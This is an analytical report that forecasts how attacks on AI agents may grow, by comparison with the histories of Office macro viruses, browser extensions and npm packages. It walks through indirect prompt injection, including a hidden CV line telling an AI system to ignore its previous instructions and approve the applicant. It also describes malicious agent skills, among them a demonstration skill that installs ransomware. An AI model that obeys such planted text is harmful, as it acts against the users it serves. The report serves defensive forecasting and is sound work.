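# Forecasting attacks on AI agents from the histories of Office macros, browser extensions and npm packages

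## What is being forecast, and why these older technologies are compared

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions for a user, such as running code, browsing the web or sending email. To do useful work, it has to read material written by strangers, including web pages, incoming messages and add-ons from public catalogues. Some of those strangers will write text meant to make the agent act against the user.

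Like AI agents, some older software let content from strangers trigger actions. Microsoft Office let documents carry small programs. Web browsers accepted plug-ins and later extensions. The package manager npm, which programmers use to fetch ready-made JavaScript code, ran commands that came with the packages it downloaded. Attackers exploited all three, and the software makers eventually tightened the rules. The dates of those attacks and rule changes can inform forecasts of how fast attacks on AI agents will grow and when protections will become standard.

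A protection counts as standard, or as a defensive norm, only when it is on by default across a platform or when a law, a technical standard or a registry (a public catalogue from which users install packages, extensions or skills) requires it. An optional setting does not qualify, because it protects only the users who turn it on.

### The older technologies

Microsoft defines a macro as a series of commands that automates a repeated task. A clerk who receives sales figures every month might record a macro that sorts the rows, adds the totals and draws the chart. The macro is stored in the file, so anyone who opens the workbook also receives the macro, even if a stranger emailed it to them. Microsoft warns users never to enable macros unless they are sure what the macros do, and adds that nobody needs them just to view or edit a file. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by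 default in Office* explains that attackers commonly used macros to deliver malware and ransomware, so Office now blocks macros by default in files from the internet.

A browser plug-in is a component that users install so that the browser can handle content it cannot handle by itself. The best-known example in *Plugin*, an entry in MDN's reference for web developers, is Adobe Flash Player. Once a user installed it, Flash games and videos played on any site that offered them. Adobe was a familiar company, but whoever had made the Flash file was usually a stranger to the user. Browser makers phased plug-ins out between 2016 and 2021, and no major browser supports them today.

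A browser extension adds features to the browser itself. MDN's *What are extensions?* gives the ad blocker uBlock Origin as one example. To remove an ad, an extension must be able to read and change the pages its user visits, and browsers give it programming interfaces that the code in an ordinary web page lacks. A dishonest extension could use the same access to read the user's balance on a bank's web page.

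An npm package is a bundle of reusable code. A developer whose website needs to resize photographs can install a package that does it, and npm also fetches any other packages that package depends on. Some packages include an install script, a set of commands for npm to run during installation. Legitimate install scripts mostly compile C or C++ code for the particular machine. npm's *scripts* documentation, which describes version 11, lists the points during installation when these commands run. Very few packages need install scripts, but *npm's defaults are bad* (2026) points out that npm let every package run them, including indirect dependencies the developer had never heard of. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that npm would stop running dependencies' install scripts unless the developer had approved them, and Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install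 Scripts Off by Default*, reported the release on July 8, 2026.

### Agents and their skills

In *AI Injection Attacks*, Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft's Defender security products, gives the example of asking an agent to book a table for two at a nice restaurant, order flowers, and email a calendar reminder to the user's wife. The agent needs a browser, a way to pay and an email account to do this. Lawrence argues that running it in an isolated environment without them would make it safe but much less useful. Much of the difficulty of protecting agents comes from this tradeoff.

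An agent skill is an add-on consisting of a folder of written instructions, often with scripts. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced the format with a skill for filling in PDF forms. The agent at first loads only the skill's name and description. When a user asks for help with a form, the agent reads the full instructions and can then run a small bundled program that lists the form's fields. Agent Skills, the site that documents the format, calls this progressive disclosure because the agent loads each layer only when a task requires it. Anthropic warned in the same announcement that a malicious skill could direct the agent to leak data or take actions the user never intended. It advised installing skills only from trusted sources and reading through any others first.

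Public registries of skills followed within months, mostly modeled on the package registries. *Skills registry threat models* (2026) notes that a skill can also list packages from npm and several other package managers as dependencies, so installing one skill may trigger a series of ordinary package installations, each with its own risks.

### What the cases have in common

All of these technologies take in untrusted content, meaning anything a program opens, loads or reads whose author the user has no reason to trust. Software on the user's side then lets that content use some of the user's powers, and the user can't easily tell beforehand what the content will do with them.

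| Technology | What the stranger supplies | What gives it power | What the user can easily see beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office macro | A document | Office runs the commands inside it | The document, and perhaps a warning |
| Browser plug-in | A file on a web page | The plug-in processes the file on the user's computer | The page |
| Browser extension | The extension | The browser lets it read and change pages | A name and a description |
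| npm package | The package and its dependencies | npm runs install scripts; the developer's program runs the rest | A name and a description |
| Agent reading content | A web page, email or document | The model may follow instructions in the text, using the user's tools | The visible part of the text |
| Agent skill | A folder of instructions and scripts | The agent follows the instructions and runs the scripts | A name and a description |

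The last column matters most for security, because that is where a user's consent no longer gives much protection. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the mismatch between what users approve and what skills do a consent gap. Its example is a skill that security researchers built in December 2025. The skill was presented as a tool for making animated images, but once a user had approved it, it could download and run ransomware without asking again. This was a demonstration, and an attack counts as "in the wild" only when attackers are found using it.

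The power given to the stranger's content varies a good deal. Liu, Wang and colleagues report that browser extensions run in a sandbox, which limits what they can reach, and that extension stores vet them moderately. npm packages and agent skills both get full code execution after minimal vetting. The largest difference in their comparison is autonomy, the freedom to decide what to do next, which they rate as none for extensions and packages and high for skills.

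An agent can also receive material from strangers in two ways, which most of the older technologies did not. Its user may choose to install a skill, much as people install extensions and packages, or the agent may come across a web page or an email while working. The closer precedents for the second case are the document attached to a message and the Flash file on a website. The Office and plug-in histories are therefore relevant mainly to what agents read, and the extension and npm histories mainly to what their users install.

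### Indirect prompt injection

Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that an agent reads, which the agent then follows. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the idea. Until then, people had mostly assumed that whoever attacked a language model would be the person typing to it. A fairly harmless example comes from David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. With the steps spelled out, it goes like this:

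1. A job applicant adds a line of hidden text to a CV, for instance in white letters on a white background, telling any AI system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview.
2. A recruiter who knows nothing about this asks an AI system to score the applications against the job requirements.
3. The system opens the CV and puts its text into the prompt, alongside the recruiter's request.
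4. The model may take the hidden line for part of what it has to do, and approve the applicant.
5. If the system can also send email, it may go on to issue the invitation.

The applicant never had access to the recruiter's system. Writing something that the system would later read was enough.

Step 4 is possible because a language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text it is given, and nothing in that process firmly separates a request from the material the request is about. Developers can make the attack harder by marking the material as data or by training the model to give the user's instructions priority. David C doubts that such measures will ever stop it completely, and prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that can be tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them.

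The comparison with older technologies rests on an argument by Greshake and colleagues that when a model retrieves outside text, processing it is analogous to running arbitrary code. For an agent, a page that a person could read safely is more like a document with a macro in it. Attacks might also spread in similar ways. *The Promptware Kill Chain* describes injected instructions that get an email assistant to forward them to all of its user's contacts, as a computer virus would.

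This report forecasts agent exploitation, in which an attacker gets someone else's agent to act against its user or operator. It excludes attacks that people carry out with their own agents. For example, Liu, Wang and colleagues describe the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, in which state-sponsored attackers used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to explore networks and harvest credentials, with 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work running autonomously. The campaign was serious, but it falls outside the forecast because the agent was working for the people who launched it. If attackers used an agent to write malicious skills, and those skills then turned other people's agents against their users, only the second step would count.

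### Starting from similar cases

Forecasting from a reference class means starting from how similar cases went, then adjusting for whatever is unusual about the new one. Someone planning a new kitchen, for example, could ask ten neighbours how long theirs took instead of adding up the builder's estimates for each job. If the answers run from eight to fourteen weeks, eleven is a reasonable first guess, and having to take down a wall is a reason to go higher. The neighbours' times already include the late deliveries and burst pipes that plans leave out. For agents, the similar cases are macros, plug-ins and extensions, and npm packages, and the usual measurement is the number of years between two dated events.

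Steve Newman's *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* (2025) briefly compares AI agents with personal computers, which went on sale in the late 1970s and had a serious virus problem 10 to 15 years later. Newman was therefore not surprised that agents had so far had a quiet start, but expected the quiet to be shorter this time because things move faster now. David C instead uses SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a website ends up as a command to its database. Researchers first described it in the 1990s, and by David C's account it peaked around 2010. These two intervals shouldn't be averaged, because Newman's runs from the product's launch to serious trouble and David C's runs from the attack's first description to its peak. A forecaster has to decide first which cases to use and what to measure in them.

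### How far the comparison carries

People who work on agent security have repeatedly drawn comparisons like these, but they disagree about how much can be concluded from them. *Agentic AI Security* (2026), a short essay by a practitioner, makes the boldest claim, arguing that agents are repeating the history of computer security, including its defences, at higher speed. It compares prompt injection to an early operating mode of Intel processors in which programs and data shared memory with no barrier between them. Hardware and operating systems later added barriers, and the essay predicts a similar change for agents.

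In *Trust Without Verification* (2026), Doug Seven argues that skills repeat the choices that hurt npm, the Python registry PyPI and Docker, a system for distributing ready-to-run software. As with those systems, anyone can publish and few people check what is published. Seven also says that skills run with higher privileges than npm packages. That seems overstated, since an npm install script already runs with the developer's own access to the machine. Seven's other distinction is more convincing. A skill can influence the agent's reasoning, for example by telling it that security warnings are only test messages, while npm packages had no comparable reasoning to influence.

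Researchers disagree about how new these attacks are. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, compared malicious skills with browser extensions, Android malware and package registries. They recognised many of the techniques, but found most of the harmful content in the skills' written instructions, which have no parallel in the older registries. They also argue that skills are maturing faster than those earlier technologies did. *MalSkillBench* (2026), which examined 703 malicious skills from the registry ClawHub, classes most of them as familiar supply-chain abuse in a new setting. The two studies drew on different registries, and a few large campaigns account for much of both samples, so the disagreement may partly reflect which attackers were active on which registries.

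Newman points out that in 1995 engineers already knew how to build a secure operating system, and Microsoft's problem was moving everyone onto one. Nobody knows how to build a secure language model, even in principle. David C similarly calls the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection dangerous, because SQL injection has a reliable fix and developers who assume that prompt injection has one too will build systems that depend on it. Yet David C also thinks the history of breaches could repeat itself if companies put language models into most of their software before designing for the risk.

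Attackers may well behave as they did before, even if the old remedies fit agents badly. Office can show a document without running its macros, and npm can install most packages without running their scripts, but an agent asked to summarise a web page has to read the page.

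## Choosing the cases, the milestones and the counts

Before calculating anything, the forecaster has to choose which older technologies to include, which events in their histories to date, and what to count as an attack. Each choice can change a forecast severalfold, so the forecaster should make and write down all three before collecting any numbers. Gilliland (2014), in *Forecasting new products (Part 3)*, concedes that forecasting from similar cases still takes judgment at every step, such as deciding which odd cases to drop. A fixed procedure lets other people see each decision and challenge it.

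### Step 1: Choose the cases

People remember Office macros, browser extensions and npm packages as security problems because attackers exploited them. Using only these three cases to estimate how often attackers exploit such technologies would therefore give a rate of 100%, a result of selection bias. To correct for it, a forecaster has to look for technologies that gave strangers' content similar power but were attacked late or never.

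Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, retell a story that shows how much missing cases matter. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and a small team were designing a course for Israeli high schools and expected to need 18 to 30 months to prepare a proposal. Kahneman then asked the most experienced member to think of similar projects. About 40 percent of those teams had given up, and none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. If the team had looked only at finished projects, they would have learned how long the work could take but not how often teams gave up.

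For macros, the missing cases are the rivals of Microsoft Office. The spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 had macros long before Word became a target, and businesses used them heavily. *Computer Chronicles Revisited 70*, a blog post about a 1986 television programme, suggests that they may have been the most popular business programming language of the late 1980s. In *Throwback Thursday*, the antivirus researcher Muttik (1999) writes that someone had proved long before that a 1-2-3 macro could copy itself from file to file, but such viruses never became a problem. The macro language could reach files only through the program's menus, so users would have seen the infection happen on screen.

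The word processor Ami Pro kept each macro in a separate file. *MS WORD 6.x MACRO VIRUSES FAQ V2.0* (Martin, 1996) explains that people who copied a document would probably leave the macro behind. As a result, the Ami Pro virus Green Stripe could hardly spread.

The lack of macro virus outbreaks in WordPerfect is harder to explain. In April 1997 McAfee's *Macro Viruses* listed no known macro viruses in the wild for WordPerfect, 1-2-3 or Ami Pro. Researchers had discussed the danger since the 1980s, and O'Reilly's *Macro Viruses* recalls that the antivirus industry was perplexed when macro viruses did not spread widely in 1-2-3 or WordPerfect. Its only explanation is a guess that virus writers were waiting for the right application.

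Including these cases changes the base rate, the share of similar cases in which something happened. According to Muttik, macro viruses for Word, Excel and PowerPoint were in the wild by September 1999, while those for Ami Pro, CorelDRAW and the database Access were only experiments. With 1-2-3 and WordPerfect added, three of eight programs had macro viruses in the wild, whereas a forecaster who looked only at Word would have counted one of one. Three in eight is a rough figure because all three attacked programs came from one company and attackers could reuse what they learned.

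| Case | Record | Effect on the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lotus 1-2-3 | Macros popular by 1986; no known virus in the wild in April 1997 | Lowers the chance of attack and adds a wait of more than ten years |
| WordPerfect | No known virus in the wild in April 1997 | Lowers the chance of attack, with no clear reason to leave it out |
| Ami Pro | A virus existed but hardly spread | Lowers the chance that a demonstration leads to attacks |
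| PowerPoint | Minimal risk in April 1997; a virus in the wild by September 1999 | Counts as an attack, but a late one, so it lengthens the usual wait |

Every negative case needs a date because it can later become positive, as PowerPoint did. A forecaster working in 1997 would have classed both PowerPoint and Access as "never attacked". McAfee's guide rated both as minimal risks that would grow. Within two and a half years that prediction had come true for PowerPoint, while Access still had only experimental viruses.

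If a technology had not been attacked when someone last checked, the right entry is the wait up to that check, written as a minimum such as "more than ten years". Suppose one technology went one year before its first attack, another went three, and a third has gone more than ten without one. The median wait is three years, but it falls to two if the forecaster drops the third case because it has no end date.

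How much weight a negative case deserves depends on why the attacks didn't come. CIAC's *Winword Macro Viruses* (1996), a bulletin from the US Department of Energy's computer incident team, says that macro viruses are possible because some macros run automatically when something happens, such as a file being opened. Instructions hidden in an email can set off an agent in much the same way, and they travel inside the email. An agent working unattended is therefore closer to Word than to 1-2-3 or Ami Pro, while an agent whose user watches every step is closer to 1-2-3.

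#### Rating how similar the cases are

Green and Armstrong designed a procedure to stop people from seizing on the first comparison that supports what they already think. An administrator describes the situation to be forecast and recruits at least five experts. Each expert lists as many similar cases as possible, notes the similarities and differences, and rates each case from 0 (no similarity) to 10 (high similarity). The expert also says which outcome each case suggests. The administrator then uses a rule chosen in advance to turn these answers into a forecast.

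One expert was asked how a hostile bid for a telephone company would end, and listed a bank takeover rated 8, a merger of government agencies rated 4 and a merger of facilities rated 3. Green and Armstrong's rule was to forecast the same outcome as in the highest-rated case, which here was the bank takeover.

The test of the method used eight real conflicts, including strikes, takeovers and a dispute over water. Guessing at random would have been right 28 percent of the time. Experts using unaided judgment were right 32 percent of the time, and those using the structured method 46 percent. Forecasts from experts who thought of two or more cases were right 56 percent of the time, against 38 percent for those who thought of only one. The rule used only the top-rated case, so the extra cases must have helped indirectly. Perhaps people who can think of several cases have a better one to rank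 first, or know more.

The fixed rule was also right more often than experts when their forecasts contradicted their own cases. In 22 such instances, the experts were right 25 percent of the time, while the rule, applied to the same cases, was right 45 percent of the time.

A later test found a smaller benefit. In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014) asked experts to predict the results of two government schemes, one subsidising students' laptops and one training parents in internet safety. Thinking of similar cases improved accuracy by 8.4 percent on average. The experts made the final forecasts themselves, without a fixed rule, which may be partly why the benefit was smaller. A group of five who compared cases over dinner improved accuracy by 54.4 percent, although Green and Armstrong had found no benefit from collaboration.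 Neither study is large enough to establish whether collaboration helps.

Most of the questions in these tests asked what would happen or how many people would take part. Only two asked about a length of time: how long a players' strike would last, and how many weeks it would take for half the eligible students to join the laptop scheme. The tests therefore provide little evidence for using the method to forecast dates. They do support listing several cases, rating them before looking at their outcomes, and sticking to a rule. For example, a forecaster might rate Word macros above npm packages for an agent that reads email, but below them for agent skills.

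A short record without accidents can mislead even when the case is a close match. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Maine, it relied on the British port of Milford Haven as the most comparable site. Critics pointed out that Milford Haven hadn't operated long enough to show it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

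### Step 2: Define the milestones

A milestone is a dated stage that can be found in every history, and a lag is the time between two milestones. The definitions have to fit a spreadsheet macro and an AI agent equally well, so they can't include anything tied to one technology, such as the first virus.

| Milestone | What counts |
|---|---|
| Release | The public gets the feature that lets strangers' content act |
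| Wide use | The product is a standard choice in its market, with that feature available to ordinary users |
| First demonstration | Someone builds a working example of an attack |
| First attack in the wild | An attacker uses the technique on people who never agreed to a test |
| First attack for profit | The attacker is after money, or data that can be turned into money |
| First mass event | One attack or campaign reaches thousands of users or machines |
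| First warning | The software alerts the user before the content acts |
| First administrator control | An organisation can restrict the feature for all its users |
| Default block | The content cannot act unless the user or administrator deliberately allows it |
| Removal | The maker withdraws the feature |

The easiest mistake here is to combine dates from different sources without checking that the sources define the milestones the same way. For the first Word macro viruses, Muttik says that Joel McNamara wrote a demonstration virus, DMV, in December 1994 and that the first virus in the field, Concept, appeared in the summer of 1995, which gives a lag of six to nine months between demonstration and attack. However, CIAC's bulletin lists DMV among the viruses "currently in the wild", so a forecaster who relied on it could conclude that there was no lag.

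Martin adds that McNamara kept DMV private until after Concept's discovery, so the demonstration became public only after the attack. If a written warning counted as the demonstration, the lag would be about six years, because O'Reilly's book mentions a 1989 security paper on macro viruses. The table counts from the date when someone built a working example, which keeps Muttik's figure of six to nine months. But that figure doesn't measure how long attackers needed to copy the idea, because DMV wasn't yet public.

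There may have been an earlier attack using Weideroffen, a harmful Word macro that Martin describes as having reportedly been around for two years by March 1996. It did not copy itself, so a history of viruses would leave it out, but the definition above would include it if someone confirmed that attackers had used it. Concept spread widely, but its payload did nothing. It counts as an attack in the wild but not as one for profit, so those two milestones need separate rows.

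Defences can be hard to classify too. Virus Bulletin's *Throwback Thursday* (1999), the second part of Muttik's series, describes the message Word 97 showed when a document contained macros. Its three buttons were "Disable Macros", "Enable Macros" and "Do Not Open", and the first was the default. Like a default block, the message protected anyone who just pressed Enter. But it also let users run the macros with one click, and they could turn the message off permanently.

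Word 97's macro message is best counted as a warning, because users chose whether to run the macros as they opened the document. Under a default block, macros stay off unless the user takes a separate step to enable them. The distinction greatly affects the forecast. If the Word 97 message counted as a block, Microsoft would have taken about two years to introduce one after Concept, the first attack in the wild. Microsoft didn't block macros in files from the internet by default until 2022, about 27 years after Concept.

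Defences also have several dates: the announcement, the release, and the day most users have the new version. The release date is usually the easiest to find for every technology, so it is the best choice for the table. However, it makes protection look earlier than it was for anyone still running old software.

### Step 3: Choose what to count

Growth in attacks can mean more attempts, more successes, more kinds of attack or more victims, and these often change at different rates. *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?*, by Kephart and White at IBM, tracked viruses in a large population of office PCs and counted an incident each time a virus arrived from outside. An incident could involve many PCs, or none if someone found the virus on a diskette before it infected a machine. In one early six-month period, only 12 percent of incidents involved more than five PCs, but those incidents accounted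 for 59 percent of the infected machines. Counting only incidents would have made the large outbreaks look like a minor part of the problem.

Counting kinds of attack is even riskier. By early 1992, Kephart and White had collected more than 700 viruses but had seen only 15 to 20 percent of them in real incidents. White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, reported that thousands of viruses were now known and that less than 10 percent had ever been seen in an incident. Well-prepared organisations still had about one incident per quarter for every 1,000 PCs, much the same as in late 1991, so the rapid growth in the number of known viruses was a poor guide to their rate of incidents.

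A rate "for every 1,000 PCs" accounts for exposure, the number of machines that could have been attacked. Without it, growth in the number of users looks like growth in danger. Counting by PC also guards against a mistake that newspapers made with a 1991 survey by the research firm Dataquest, which reported the share of organisations that had found a virus. The *New York Times* presented this as a share of individual users. Kephart and White estimated that such reports made the problem look about 1,000 times worse than it was.

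The two shares differ so much because an organisation with more PCs is more likely to have at least one incident. If incidents occur independently at a rate of r per PC per year, an organisation with N PCs has a 1 − e^(−rN) chance of at least one in a year. Kephart and White calculated a rate of 0.42 incidents per 1,000 PCs from the survey's figures for 1990. At that rate, an organisation with 100 PCs had about a 4 percent chance of an incident that year, one with 1,000 PCs had a 34 percent chance, and one with 10,000 had a 98.5 percent chance, although the risk to each PC was the same. Figures for the percentage of companies that have had an attack on an AI agent will have the same problem unless they are reported with the number of agents the companies run.

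#### ColdApe: one infection, many reports

Zenkin (2000), in *The Number of the Beasts*, added up the monthly tables of virus reports from the magazine *Virus Bulletin*. The total for 1999 was 33,830 reports. The most reported virus that year was the macro virus ColdApe, with 8,622 reports, or 25.5 percent of the total.

The ColdApe virus sent a daily message from each infected computer to the antivirus expert Nick FitzGerald, and *Virus Bulletin* counted each message as a new incident in its table. ColdApe could add about thirty reports in a month from one infected PC, while a virus that sent no such messages might add one or none. *Virus Bulletin* eventually left ColdApe out of the table as "self-reporting".

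Removing ColdApe from the 1999 figures leaves 25,208 reports and puts another macro virus, Class, in first place with 3,216. Zenkin attributes 953 reports, or 16.8 percent of the 1998 total, to that year's leading virus, so the total must have been about 5,700. Reports therefore grew nearly sixfold in 1999 with ColdApe and about four and a half times without it. Zenkin was right that 1999 was the worst year so far, even without ColdApe, but a forecaster who projected the uncorrected rate forward would have compounded the error every year.

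#### Michelangelo: more people looking

The number of reports can show a false trend even when every report is genuine. The Michelangelo virus was set to overwrite parts of an infected PC's hard disk on March 6. In the weeks before that date in 1992, news stories predicted that it would wipe out hundreds of thousands of computers, and later millions. In some places, people queued around the block to buy antivirus software. White and colleagues' records show that virus reports rose to unprecedented levels in the two weeks before March 6.

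The disaster didn't happen. White and colleagues had estimated that ordinary hardware failures would destroy about as many hard disks that day as the virus would. Reports had risen because many people were checking their PCs for the first time and found infections that were days or weeks old. For the next few months reports were lower than before the scare, partly because people had already found viruses that would otherwise have turned up later.

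Suppose, for example, that 1,000 PCs are infected and that 5 percent of their owners notice in a normal fortnight, which produces 50 reports. If a scare raises that share to 30 percent, there are 300 reports, even though no more PCs have been infected. The owners then clean those 300 machines, leaving 700 infected, so the next normal fortnight produces 35 reports.

In White and colleagues' data, another virus, Stoned, turned up about three times as often as Michelangelo during the scare. Nothing about March 6 could have made Stoned spread faster, so the extra reports most likely came from more people checking for viruses. The same test should work for attacks on agents. If reports of one attack jump after heavy publicity, and reports of unrelated attacks jump too, the forecaster should suspect that people are looking harder.

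### Settling the count and filling in the dates

The most useful main count for agent exploitation is successful attacks per agent in use, counting each affected user or organisation once per campaign. Blocked attempts belong in a separate series because better detection can increase the number of blocked attempts while successful attacks fall. Where no one has published a good figure for the number of agents in use, it is better to give the raw count, labelled as such, than to divide by a guess.

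The dates go in a table with one column for each technology. Every cell needs one of four entries: a date, "not yet" with the date of the last check, "unknown", or "does not apply". A forecaster can work out how long the wait has lasted from a "not yet" entry, but not from an "unknown" one.

| Milestone | Office macros | Browser plug-ins | Browser extensions | npm packages | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
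| Release | | | | | |
| Wide use | | | | | |
| First demonstration | | | | | |
| First attack in the wild | | | | | |
| First attack for profit | | | | | |
| First mass event | | | | | |
| First warning | | | | | |
| First administrator control | | | | | |
| Default block | | | | | |
| Removal | | | | | |

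## Office macros, 1994 to 2022 and after

Attackers used Office macros in two waves. From 1995 until soon after 2000, macros carried viruses that copied themselves from file to file, and most virus writers gained nothing from them. From 2014, criminals used macros to install other malicious software, usually to make money. Microsoft's early defences suited the first wave much better than the second.

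### How Concept spread

Concept, the first macro virus in the wild, appeared in July 1995, according to NCSA (1997), a survey by the US National Computer Security Association. That was seven months after McNamara's unpublished demonstration, DMV.

Two features of Word made such viruses possible. A macro with a special name, such as AutoOpen, runs by itself when someone opens the document that contains it. Word also has a global template, a file that it loads whenever it starts and that can hold macros. In Virus Bulletin (1999), Muttik describes how most Word viruses used the two together:

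1. Someone opens an infected document, and a macro in it runs automatically.
2. The macro copies the virus into the global template.
3. From then on, Word loads the virus every time it starts.
4. When the user closes or saves another document, the virus copies itself into that one too.
5. The user sends the document to a colleague, and the same thing happens on the colleague's computer.

People therefore spread Concept just by doing their jobs. Ducklin (2022) recalls in *That didn’t last!* that Microsoft avoided the word "virus" and called Concept a "prank macro". Concept also got onto CDs that Microsoft issued, according to Check Point Research's *The Death of “Please Enable Macros” and What it Means* (2022).

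NCSA interviewed the people in charge of dealing with viruses at 300 large North American sites. They reported 22,416 infections by viruses they could name in the first two months of 1997, and Concept caused 10,750 (48 percent) of them. Macro viruses spread in the documents that office workers had started emailing to each other, and email attachments brought in 36 percent of macro virus infections. Attachments brought in only 2 percent of infections by boot viruses, which hide in the start-up area of a disk and so travelled mostly on diskettes.

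### Melissa

Melissa, a Word macro virus, reached companies on Friday, March 26, 1999. When someone opened the infected document, the macro emailed it to the first 50 entries in the address book. Several email programs put mailing lists at the top, so a single entry could reach a whole department.

*Special case* (1999), an excerpt from a later survey in the same series, counted 3,650 infected machines among 482,869 PCs, or 7.6 per 1,000. Most organisations had no infections. All the infected machines were in 20 organisations with 48,225 PCs in total, a rate of 76 per 1,000.

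The excerpt multiplies 7.6 by four to get a monthly rate of about 30 per 1,000, assuming that Melissa had been spreading for a week. That rate is unsuitable for forecasting because it treats the first week as typical of a month, although according to the excerpt, antivirus updates probably slowed the virus down.

Check Point Research puts the reported damage at $1.1 billion. Melissa's author made no money from it and went to prison for 20 months.

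### Infections per 1,000 PCs

The association, which became ICSA, repeated its survey every year and divided the number of infections by the number of PCs, so its survey is one of the few records from the period that adjust for exposure. ESJ's *Viruses Breed Macro-Level Headaches for Companies* gives the rates for 1996 to 1998, and Stanford University's *The Prevalence of Computer Viruses* extends them to 2000. Press reports give the rates for later years, mostly as annual averages.

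| Period | Infections per 1,000 PCs per month |
|---|---|
| January–February 1996 | 10 |
| January–February 1997 | 21 |
| January–February 1998 | 32 |
| January–February 1999 | 80 (or 88 for February alone) |
| January–February 2000 | 91 |
| 2001 | 103 or 113 |
| 2002 | 113 |
| 2003 | 108 |
| 2004 | 116 |

The figure of 88 comes from ZDNet's *Study* (1999). IT World Canada reports 113 for 2001, but AP's *Computer Viruses Rose More Slowly in 2002* gives 103 for the 2001 survey and 113 for the 2002 survey. The lower figure is more likely for 2001 because it matches the roughly 13 percent growth AP reports for that year. The last two rows come from Datamation's *Virus attacks up but infections hold steady* (2004) and TechSpot's *Virus attacks up 50 per cent* (2005). Whichever figures are right, infections rose about ninefold in four years and then nearly levelled off.

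Attempts kept rising. The later surveys also counted encounters, which include viruses that a company blocked before they infected anything. Encounters nearly doubled, from 201 per 1,000 machines per month in 2003 (Datamation) to 392 in 2004 (TechSpot), while infections rose by 7 percent.

These rates cover all viruses. Peter Tippett, ICSA's president, told ESJ that macro viruses caused much of the growth up to 1998. Stanford University attributes the jump in 1999 to two viruses that spread by email, Happy99 and Melissa, but Melissa can't have contributed because it appeared almost four weeks after the period the 1999 figure covers.

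The numbers are also much rougher than they look. Larry Bridwell of ICSA told Route Fifty's *Survey* (1998) that some respondents' answers could be off by as much as 50 percent. The 1997 survey contains two different rates for the same months. Its detailed table gives 14.9 for January and 28.0 for February, which average to the 21 in the series, but its summary gives 33. The summary multiplies an average of 85 incidents by all 300 respondents to get 25,500, but the recorded total for February was 20,388. That total divided by 85 is 240, so the average probably left out about 60 respondents who gave no number.

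Respondents probably also forgot some of January's infections. In 1997, they recalled almost twice as many infections in February as in January. Respondents in 1996 recalled 14.4 for February and 6.1 for January. Infections are unlikely to have doubled every February. Comparing the same months in different years removes much of this error, as long as people forget at a similar rate each time.

*Virus Bulletin*'s monthly tables offer a partial check on ICSA's figures. The shares Zenkin gives for each year's leading virus imply about 4,800 reports in 1996 and 4,700 in 1997, so reports stayed flat while ICSA's rate doubled. Both records show a large rise by 1999, so the long-run increase is much safer to rely on than the growth in any single year. Even if the true rate was 15 in 1996 and only 46 in 2000, it still tripled.

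### Warnings and signatures

Microsoft's first defence was a warning about macros. It first appeared in Word 7.0a, a revision of the 1995 version, and Office 97 extended it to other programs in January 1997. People whose companies used macros saw the same warning whether a budget spreadsheet was harmless or infected.

The warning also had gaps, which Darren Chi and Raul Elnitiarta of the security company Symantec list in Virus Bulletin. Word 97 did not warn users about macros in a template attached to a document, or when they printed a document by right-clicking its icon. Excel 97 did not warn them when a worksheet cell called code outside the spreadsheet. Microsoft fixed all three gaps, but many viruses switched the warnings off once they had run.

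Office 2000 let authors sign their macros. A digital signature identifies the author and becomes invalid if anyone, including a virus, changes the macros. Users could also choose among three security levels:

| Level | What happened to unsigned macros | Default in |
|---|---|---|
| High | Office disabled them without asking | Word 2000 |
| Medium | Office asked the user | Excel 2000, PowerPoint 2000 |
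| Low | Office ran them | None of these |

Signing also had weaknesses. Once a user accepted a publisher, that publisher's macros ran without warning in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. If a virus infected the computer of someone who wrote signed macros, Office could sign the virus along with their code. Viruses were already lowering the security level by changing a Windows setting. An administrator could lock that setting for everyone on Windows NT, but not on Windows 95 or 98.

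Word 2000 blocked unsigned macros by default about four years after Concept, so the usual account that Microsoft took 27 years to block macros is incomplete. At the default High security level, a person who opened an ordinary infected document had no button to enable its macros. In Office 2000, the block covered only Word. *Advanced VBA Macros Attack And Defence* (Lagadec, 2019) describes unsigned macros as disabled by default in Office 2000, XP and 2003, so Microsoft may have extended the block to the other programs in the later versions.

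### Why macro viruses declined

Macro viruses led the yearly charts from 1996 to 1999. In 2000, worms written in scripting languages took the top three places in Virus Bulletin's *Virus Prevalence*, each with more than 10 percent of reports. The leading macro virus, Marker, had 6 percent. In *VBA is not dead!*, Szappanos (2014) dates the slow decline of macro viruses from 2001 and considers them practically extinct by about 2009.

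Researchers disagree about the cause. Szappanos, Grooten (2014) in *Macro malware on the rise again*, and others who worked on antivirus software mostly credit Microsoft's security improvements. Check Point Research puts more weight on the attackers, because cybercrime was becoming a business and criminals found that a macro couldn't record keystrokes or intercept web traffic.

Both seem partly right, judging by the dates. Lagadec estimates that a change to Office took two or three years to reach most users, so Word 2000's default would have started to matter in about 2001 or 2002, just as the decline began. But the worms had already overtaken macro viruses in 2000, when most people still had older versions. At least the first part of the decline must have happened because attackers found something that spread faster.

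Ducklin points to another change, which made it harder for macros in a template to copy themselves into clean documents. This helped to kill off viruses that spread by themselves, but it didn't stop criminals from emailing one malicious document to thousands of people.

### Documents that asked for permission

By 2010, macros had again become easier to turn on. Office still disabled them at first, but it opened the document and showed a bar with a single "Enable Content" button. Lagadec notes that users now saw the document before deciding. An attacker could therefore use its contents to persuade them to enable macros.

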